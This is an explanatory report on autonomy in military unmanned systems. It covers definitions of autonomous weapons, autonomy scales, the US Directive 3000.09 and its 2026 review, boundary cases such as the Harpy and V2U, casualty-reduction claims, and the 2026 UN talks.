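# Autonomy in Military Unmanned Systems and the Aim of Minimising Casualties

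## Unmanned systems, autonomy and the promise of fewer casualties

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard (some documents use "uncrewed"). Armed forces use such systems in the air, on land and at sea to watch the enemy, carry supplies, dispose of bombs, bring back the wounded and attack. Under remote control, a distant operator steers the machine and makes its decisions over a data link. Autonomy means that the machine's own software carries out some of the work without a person's input. A common reason armed forces give for wanting these machines is that they can do work that might otherwise kill a soldier.

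The idea is about a century old. Jeffrey Caton's 2015 U.S. Army War College survey of autonomous weapons begins with the Kettering "Bug", an American flying torpedo of about 1917. It then covers two Soviet battalions of remote-controlled "Teletanks" and the Goliath, a miniature remote-controlled tank. Germany built more than 7,500 Goliaths in the Second World War. In 1972 Britain introduced the Wheelbarrow, the first unmanned ground vehicle for bomb disposal. After 2001, American forces rapidly expanded their use of ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan.

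### Removing the crew, automating a function, automating the choice of target

Taking people out of a vehicle, letting software perform a function such as driving, and letting software select whom or what to attack are three separate changes. Public discussion often conflates them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that even specialists routinely do so. In practice, these changes don't always occur together. A warship full of sailors can carry a gun that automatically detects and shoots down incoming missiles, and an aircraft with nobody in it can depend on its operators for every decision to fire.

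The MQ-9 Reaper, an American remotely piloted aircraft, has no crew on board. A pilot and a sensor operator control it by satellite link from a ground station, often on another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, while the sensor operator points the cameras and the laser that guides a missile. Enemy air defences can destroy the aircraft without harming either of them, and people still decide whether to strike. Much of what the press calls robot warfare works the same way. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, in which three aerial and two ground vehicles with machine guns killed a squad of five Russian soldiers. No Ukrainian soldier was at the scene, but drone operators controlled all five machines.

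In a self-driving supply truck, software takes over the function of driving. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that the US Army began a pilot of commercial self-driving vehicles in November 2026 at Fort Benning in Georgia, with Fort Hood in Texas as the second site. For the first few weeks, people drive the vehicles to map the routes, and demonstrations of the self-driving systems follow in phases. If the trials succeed, software will steer and brake while the vehicle carries water and rations around the base. Peck (2026) reports in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* that the Army also plans to test robots for hauling supplies in Arctic conditions at Camp Ripley, Minnesota.

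An unarmed truck has no target to select, no matter how much of its driving is automated. The main American policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), therefore excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous, and covers autonomous functions in armed ones even when a person operates them remotely. The U.S. Army War College survey considers this exclusion slightly too simple, since an out-of-control convoy truck can injure bystanders much as a stray weapon can.

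A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it and explodes. In those that hunt radars, software selects the target. A well-known example is Israel's Harpy, which attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, its users choose the area and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. In flight, a seeker detects radar emissions and software compares them with the stored signals. If they match, the weapon dives without anyone confirming the choice. The Harpy thus meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023): a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

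*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons then known to find and attack targets autonomously. Their users still set limits by fixing the flying time, the area and the category of target in advance, but left the weapon to select the particular radar and the moment of attack. A radar is unusually easy for software to recognise because it broadcasts a distinctive signal. In 2017, systems that had to recognise targets by appearance did much worse, and their performance dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Automatic target recognition has since become routine on the Ukrainian front, though usually as an aid to an operator.

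A single machine can be under remote control in some functions and autonomous in others. The American rule for unmanned aircraft, as given in the U.S. Army War College survey, treats the two as exclusive: "when it is autonomous, it is not under remote control." Caton objects that an operator may be steering the camera while an autopilot flies the aircraft, which is then both autonomous and under remote control. A more precise approach is to ask whether a person or a program performs each function (moving, navigating, recognising a target, firing). Boulanin and Verbruggen take a similar view and advise diplomats to discuss autonomy in weapon systems rather than autonomous weapons as a general class.

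### From finding a target to striking it

American forces divide an attack into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People and programs can share the work at every step.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something of possible interest | Watch camera feeds, read reports | Scan feeds and signals, flag likely objects |
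| Fix | The force establishes what the object is and where | Identify it, check it against other intelligence | Classify it, calculate its position |
| Track | Sensors follow the object | Keep the camera on it | Lock on and follow it |
| Target | The force settles whether to attack and with what | Weigh the gain against the harm, approve or refuse | Rank targets, propose a weapon, or apply criteria that people set earlier |
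| Engage | The weapon travels to the target and strikes | Steer it, release it, call it off | Navigate, home in, detonate |
| Assess | The force checks the result | Study the damage, order another strike or stop | Compare images from before and after |

In the war in Ukraine, people still do most of this work. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the team behind a typical strike with a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that its pilot steers through an onboard camera. While the pilot flies the drone, a second operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds. An engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to engage. In all, three to six people may work on one drone's strike against one target.

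Software is used at two levels in this process. On the drone itself, it helps with navigation and target recognition. Above the individual drone, Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and reports that civilians submit through a chatbot, so that units share one picture of the front. Even when a commander makes the final decision on every strike, software that finds, identifies and ranks targets has filtered the information behind that decision. For this reason, CSIS wants the official definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the munitions themselves.

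The same analysis states that nobody has yet fielded a drone that performs the entire sequence unaided, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which suggests that even careful writers use "fully autonomous" loosely.

A common shorthand describes a person's role in these steps. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to act. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", it proceeds without supervision. The shorthand works best for one step at a time. The Harpy's users are out of the loop once it is in the air, but they did part of the finding and targeting beforehand by choosing the area and the signals. In this case, autonomy moved the human decision earlier, when the people making it knew less about what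 the weapon would meet.

Automating the later steps also lets a drone finish an attack after it loses contact with its operator, which gives forces a reason to automate that has little to do with safety. Most unmanned systems need a continuous link to an operator, and jamming, hills or distance can break it. Without this automation, a drone that loses its link usually crashes or drifts off course.

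### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out three rules that apply to every attack in which civilians could come to harm. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the basic principles. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives; civilians lose their protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation. The deaths of enemy combatants do not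 count as harm in this calculation. The rule of precautions in attack requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive.

These rules apply at different steps of the kill chain, and automation affects them differently. If a loitering munition detects a military air-defence radar next to an apartment block, matching the signal may be enough to establish that the radar is a lawful target, but it does not show how many people are in the building. Somebody must therefore have weighed that risk before launch, for every place in the search area where a radar might have stood. Automation can also prevent people from fulfilling the duty to cancel an attack. A Reaper crew that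 sees a child walk into view can hold fire, or may be able to steer a missile away in its last seconds, but nobody can call off a munition that has no link to its users. The Department of Defense directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to comply with the law of war. It also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and weapons that break off an attack or request new instructions if they cannot complete it within the intended time and area.

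### The casualty-minimisation rationale

The simplest rationale for unmanned systems is that when a machine does a dangerous job in a soldier's place, the soldier is not there to be killed or injured. American officials have long spoken of giving robots the "dull, dangerous, and dirty" tasks. *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report to Congress, repeats the phrase when it names lower risk to soldiers and marines as a possible benefit. Removing the crew can also spare others the risk of rescuing them. When the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in April 2026, the operation to bring home its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS's analysis.

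Ukraine makes the claim of fewer casualties on the largest scale. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) reports that ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, and that each mission represents soldiers' "lives potentially saved". *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Ukrainians lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Six failed attempts by human rescue teams would have been a catastrophe. Logistics and evacuation are also far more typical than robot combat, making up roughly 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks in one Ukrainian assault brigade.

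None of this depends on software selecting targets, and little of it depends on autonomy of any kind. Remote control already removes the driver from the truck and the pilot from the aircraft. Anyone arguing for more autonomy has to show that it prevents casualties which remote control would not, for example by keeping an evacuation robot moving after its link fails. Many of the motives that Boulanin and Verbruggen found for military interest in autonomy, among them speed, reach, coordination and a smaller wage bill, would apply even if no soldiers were in danger. The base-vehicle trials in Georgia and Texas also have mixed aims. An Army official told Nieberg that soldiers would work more safely, but the programme's stated goals are to reduce the demand on personnel and lower transport costs.

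The rationale also leaves unclear whose casualties should fall. The Ukrainian ministry's statement concerns Ukrainian service members. The five Russians at Dobropillya died in an operation with no Ukrainian soldiers at the scene, and a tally of missions contains no information about civilians. Casualties could therefore fall for one group but not for another.

It is also unclear what the robot missions should be compared with. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* reports a speech in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy cited 22,000 robot missions in three months and concluded that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times". Taken literally, this assumes that a soldier would otherwise have made every trip and died each time. But soldiers survive many supply runs, and heavy aerial drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions,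 so a ground robot may be replacing another machine. The assault brigade in Bidochko's account raised its robotic deliveries from 30 tons a month to 300 in a year, and it is hard to know how much of that load soldiers would otherwise have carried. The ministry's "potentially" is safer. A real estimate would have to establish what the force would have done without the robots and how many soldiers would have died doing it.

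Anyone assessing whether unmanned systems reduce casualties has to choose whether to count them over a single mission, a campaign or the whole war. A robot may spare a soldier on one supply run, but casualties may rise later if the same army uses robots to hold a position it would otherwise have abandoned, or if its opponent learns to target the operators.

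## What "fully autonomous" means in military research and doctrine

Engineers and diplomats mean different things by "fully autonomous." In robotics research, the phrase describes a machine that can carry out a whole mission unaided, such as mapping a tunnel or bombing a bridge. In the debate about weapons, it describes a machine that can select and engage targets unaided, even if it can do little else. A self-driving ambulance might one day meet the research definition, but it would not meet the weapons definition because it carries no weapon. The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, could already select its own targets in the early 1990s, though it could do almost nothing else.

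### Scales of autonomy in research

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* in 1978 as a study for the US Navy. An operator on a ship who steers a robot arm on the seabed gets delayed signals and poor pictures, so it makes sense to give some of the work to a computer on the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing a decision between the operator and the computer. The table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which later writers usually cite.

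| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
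| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

If the operator does nothing, the computer waits at level five but goes ahead at level six. This is a large difference for a weapon, because an operator who is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming will often do nothing.

Full autonomy on this scale requires only that the computer act without human involvement, however simple the task. A landmine meets the description of level ten because a footstep sets it off without anyone being consulted or informed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also pointed out that one system can operate at several levels at once. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. A drone that finds and ranks vehicles by itself but waits for permission to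 attack is highly automated in the first two stages and at level five in the third.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a measure of what an unmanned aircraft can do. Bruce Clough, an engineer there, set out its autonomous control levels in a 2002 paper called *Metrics, Schmetrics!*

| Level | Name | Roughly what the aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Follow a pilot's commands |
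| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Fly a stored route and abort by a stored plan |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Switch to other stored or uploaded plans |
| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults and events | Compensate for most control failures, or return to base |
| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Replan its own route when something happens |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Follow a group plan and avoid the other aircraft |
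| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Work out with the group how to reach a tactical goal |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Predict enemy movements over a short range and time |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infer enemy tactics and choose targets of opportunity |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Infer enemy strategy and pursue a strategic goal as a group, unsupervised |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Know everything in the battlespace and act with total independence |

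Level ten, the top level, requires more than any human pilot can manage, since no pilot knows everything that is going on in a battle. It is therefore more useful as a limit than as a specification. The order of the levels is also a problem. A Harpy flies a stored mission, which is a level one ability, and chooses its own targets, which first appears at level eight, but it has none of the abilities in between.

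A third framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), tried to avoid squeezing everything into one number. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, began work on it with military and civilian agencies in 2003. ALFUS scores a system on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers the number and variety of subtasks, the coordination they need and how much the system has to know about its situation.
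- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, moving objects and radio interference.
- Human independence rises as operators step in less often, for less time and with less effort.

At level 10, the top of the ALFUS scale, a system performs the most complex missions in extreme environments with almost no human interaction. The framework's glossary also defines "fully autonomous" as a mode of operation in which a system accomplishes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner that finishes the living room is fully autonomous by the glossary definition but far below level 10. The Harpy would score high on independence once launched but low on mission complexity. A manufacturer that calls a military vehicle "fully autonomous" could be using either meaning, so readers can conclude little from the term unless the manufacturer also states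 the mission and the surroundings.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department abandon levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels drew too much attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its supervisors work together. An aircraft may cruise under software, pass to a pilot's control over the target and fly itself home after its link fails, yet the levels implied that autonomy comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle stays on one step for an entire mission. Designers who treat the levels as goals may also automate a function just to reach the next one, without asking whether the crew needs it.

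The board proposed that designers instead decide how to divide decisions between the machine and people, from the operator up to the commander, and how that division should change during a mission. They should also state the trade-offs. For instance, a plan that software has optimised for expected conditions may work badly when something unexpected happens. The board added that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier or a sailor is, because people supervise all of them at some level. That is true of a whole mission, since somebody launched the Harpy, but it is less useful to a person near the radar, for whom it matters whether anyone looked at this target before the weapon dived.

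### SS-RICS, a laboratory robot

Researchers often describe their aims in terms that none of these scales captures. *Developing a Psychologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture for Robotic Control* (2006) describes the Symbolic and Subsymbolic Robotics Intelligence Control System (SS-RICS), which Troy Kelley developed at the US Army Research Laboratory to control mobile robots. The upper layer of SS-RICS is a production system, a set of if-then rules that fire one at a time in pursuit of a goal, as in psychologists' models of human thought. The lower layer is a collection of simple algorithms that run in parallel and handle processing closer to the sensors, such as finding a door in the sensor data so that the rules can reason about it.

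Kelley said his goal was a system that would go through the same stages of mental development as a human infant. One problem he took up was object permanence, the understanding, acquired in infancy, that a thing still exists after it goes out of sight. A sentry robot without it would lose track of a man as soon as he stepped behind a wall.

A robot that reached this goal would be far more capable than a Harpy, but it would not be an autonomous weapon unless somebody armed it and allowed it to choose targets. Engineers can work on "full autonomy" in this sense without deciding whether a machine should fire. The purposes that laboratories and their funders give for such work, including saving soldiers' lives, are separate from how the software works.

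### The American directive

Officials need a narrower test for weapons policy, because they have to know which weapons to examine before anyone builds or uses them. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first American policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The U.S. Department of Defense later replaced it with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

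The directive defines three types of weapon system. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Writers often present the three as rising levels of autonomy, even though the second is a subset of the first.

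A semi-autonomous weapon can automate nearly every step of the kill chain, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and home in on the target.

The directive describes a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. If an operator sends a missile at six particular tanks by a river, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, but it is an autonomous one if the operator sends it to find any tank of that model.

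The Department's semi-autonomous category also includes certain homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. The crew's tactics and procedures must "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The weapon may be unable to tell a selected tank from any other, so its classification depends on how carefully people aim it and how little has changed by the time it arrives.

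The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said the standard does not require manual control of the weapon, but refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who studies an area, sets limits and launches a munition might therefore meet the standard without seeing the target. This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where nobody has time to approve each shot, but it also makes the standard easy to meet, since the department that wants the weapon decides what is appropriate.

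The directive bans no class of weapon. It requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended to work autonomously | No |
| Operator-supervised, intercepting sudden or massed attacks on bases or vehicles with people in them, against materiel (equipment) only | No |
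| Operator-supervised, defending deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, against materiel only | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force such as jamming, against materiel only | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps each engagement within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon, the training and the procedures work under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. An approved weapon needs a new review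 if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military need.

The "materiel only" restriction protects people less than its wording may suggest, because a crewed boat counts as materiel and a gun that fires on it may kill the crew. Under the restriction, weapons that pick out individual people still need senior review.

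The Department of Defense's exemptions have grown since 2012. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons when they defended "manned installations" or "manned platforms", so the exemption applied where American lives were at stake. Since 2023 it has also covered the defence of vehicles with nobody aboard. Under the 2012 text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact, it was not to select any target that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 exemption omits this rule and depends instead on whether the weapon has any mode "intended" to work autonomously. Jamming is common in current wars, and the older rule dealt more directly with lost contact, the situation in which a drone is most likely to be on its own.

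The directive aims to reduce failures, which isn't the same as reducing deaths. An "unintended engagement" is an attack on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit, and the term includes collateral damage beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. A weapon that kills enemy soldiers, or causes civilian deaths within those limits, has therefore not failed. The Department wants to keep the risk of unintended engagements at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk.

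### How other definitions draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a definition close to the American one but describes what happens from the user's perspective. In its 2021 position, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target or know precisely when and where it will strike. The ICRC regards mines as a rudimentary example, whereas the American directive excludes them. The ICRC wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use.

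Britain for a time used a much more demanding definition. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would grasp what its commander wanted, perceive its surroundings and choose among courses of action. No weapon of the time could do that, so the Ministry of Defence could state that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Yet Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns, which can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles automatically. Under the American definition, a Phalanx in that mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition differed from those of most other governments.

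Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judge that the British wording served a political purpose by letting the government reject autonomous weapons as it had defined them. They note that the 2022 doctrine softened the definition but left it narrower than the American one. The ministry then stated that it had no armed autonomous aircraft systems and did not intend to develop them.

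China's position narrows the class even further. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- It works without human intervention or control for the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and extends its own abilities beyond what people expect.

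Few armed forces would want a weapon like that. A weapon that attacks regardless of the target already breaks the rule of distinction, so banning the class would add little to existing law. China declared its support that year for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable but accepted highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control.

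The table applies the four definitions to real weapons. The entries follow from the wording and are not official rulings.

| Weapon | United States, 2023 | Red Cross, 2021 | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, supervised | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
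| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that waits for approval of each target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

No weapon on the list counts as autonomous under the British or Chinese definition. A government using either definition could therefore support a complete ban on autonomous weapons without giving up anything on the list, and civilians would still face the same weapons.

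Scholars have also proposed demanding definitions. Lundgren and Wood discuss one by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon properly, because it might behave differently after the test. Using it would then be illegal by definition, leaving nothing to debate.

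The objection is sound against any definition that requires a weapon to keep learning after launch. It is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, in which changing the rules is optional. A change of internal state can be as simple as a Harpy's switch from searching to diving, which engineers can test. The definition may therefore cover more weapons than its critics suppose.

Broad definitions also cause problems. Lundgren and Wood point out that, read literally, the American definition covers attack dogs and the "bat bombs" of the Second World War, an American project to drop bats carrying small incendiaries on Japan. It might also cover a chatbot that picks out foreign users and sends them propaganda. A broken weapon would fall outside the definition until it could select targets again, which is a problem for a regulation. Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition limited to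 machines that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time, "if properly functioning". Lawmakers could then add terms for a particular purpose, for example to specify whether the weapon attacks people or objects. This seems more practical, because a rule meant to protect civilians has to distinguish between a Phalanx firing at missiles over open sea and a drone attacking people in a town, which a single definition of autonomy cannot do.

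### Weapons near the boundary

The Harpy counts as autonomous under the American definition because a kind of radar signal defines a type of target rather than a particular group of targets. Russia's V2U is harder to classify because outsiders depend on reports about it. Just Security reports that Russia deployed this loitering munition in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. Its sensors and software reportedly let it perceive, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. If that is accurate, the V2U is an autonomous weapon. However, the source is Russia's opponent, and a drone that can select targets may not have done so in a particular attack, since people may have chosen some of the targets before launch.

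There is similar uncertainty about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, according to Just Security. Anduril has advertised an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve or abort each attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the decision to let it act alone.

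The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, so a drone that could select targets but has orders to wait seems to meet both definitions. Intention decides whether such a weapon needs senior review, because the exemption applies to semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously. A software update, or a change of orders during a war, might then be all that separates the two categories. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval, but the enemy or a nearby civilian can't tell from the drone which rule is in force.

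In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could adjust its own flight path, identify and prioritise targets with its camera and detonate on impact. A row of parked bombers resembles the directive's example of a particular flight of aircraft, so a drone that finished an attack on such a group would count as semi-autonomous, even if software chose which bomber to hit. The old American rule on lost links would also have allowed the attack, because people had already chosen the group. This is an easy case because parked aircraft are large, distinctive and stationary.

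Just Security describes a harder case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The original formation seems to be a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

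A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by the time the swarm takes off the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, and the circle keeps growing during the flight. The swarm may meet tanks from another unit, or vehicles that only look like tanks, and it has no obvious way to identify the ones the commander saw. Searching for "tanks in this area" comes close to searching for a type of target, which the directive treats as autonomous. The commander's judgment about civilians is also out of date, because it concerned the place where the formation stood, and some of the tanks may now be parked between houses.

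Soldiers routinely pursue scattered enemies without a commander approving each tank again, but a tank crew in pursuit looks at what it is about to shoot and what is beside it. The case for letting drones continue without new approval is much stronger if they can do this reliably. Otherwise, the safer rule is for permission to lapse when the group breaks up, so that the drones must request approval again or end the attack. The directive already requires something similar when a weapon can't finish within the intended time and area, and a revision could extend the rule to changes in the target.

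### The 2026 review of the directive

President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a further review every year. The annual reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Trump signed the memorandum a few months after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic publicly disagreed, in part over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons.

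A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). He argued that allies might respond by withdrawing American access to bases or airspace, and that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Gallego links the safety of civilians to that of American forces, although the two are often treated as competing aims in arguments about autonomous weapons.

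Just Security recommends keeping the directive's structure but clarifying its definitions. The Pentagon would specify how narrowly a target group must be defined, and settle the status of AI that plans operations or proposes targets but doesn't fire weapons. The CSIS analysts similarly call for covering software that selects targets for other weapons. Because the directive applies to weapon systems, a semi-autonomous missile may comply fully even if a program at headquarters picks its targets and an operator approves a long list of them that he has no time to check.

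The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, although a 2023 law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. In November, Lundgren and Wood still treated the 2023 version as current.

The Pentagon has meanwhile continued setting up the organisation that would use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for a new four-star command for drones and robots, which is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The schedule covers robotics careers, new powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander. Vincent mentions no deadline for the weapons policy.

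Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the existing rules. DefenseScoop says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. But the directive allows such weapons once the officials approve them, and the Pentagon has not said that it fields none.

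### What the UN talks adopted in 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on three years of work. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) questions this outcome in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?" Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group also reached consensus on elements of a future instrument but did not settle what kind of instrument it would be.

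Lundgren and Wood report that the agreed definition largely follows the American one, describing a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". They find this too broad because it could cover an interceptor aimed only at a missile, if debris from the missile kills people in the town below. In a ban on weapons that target people, the definition would therefore cover the wrong weapons, but a rule about precautions for civilians should count deaths from falling debris like any others.

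Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but gave states enough to begin negotiating a treaty. The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiations, which any one of them could block because the convention works by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

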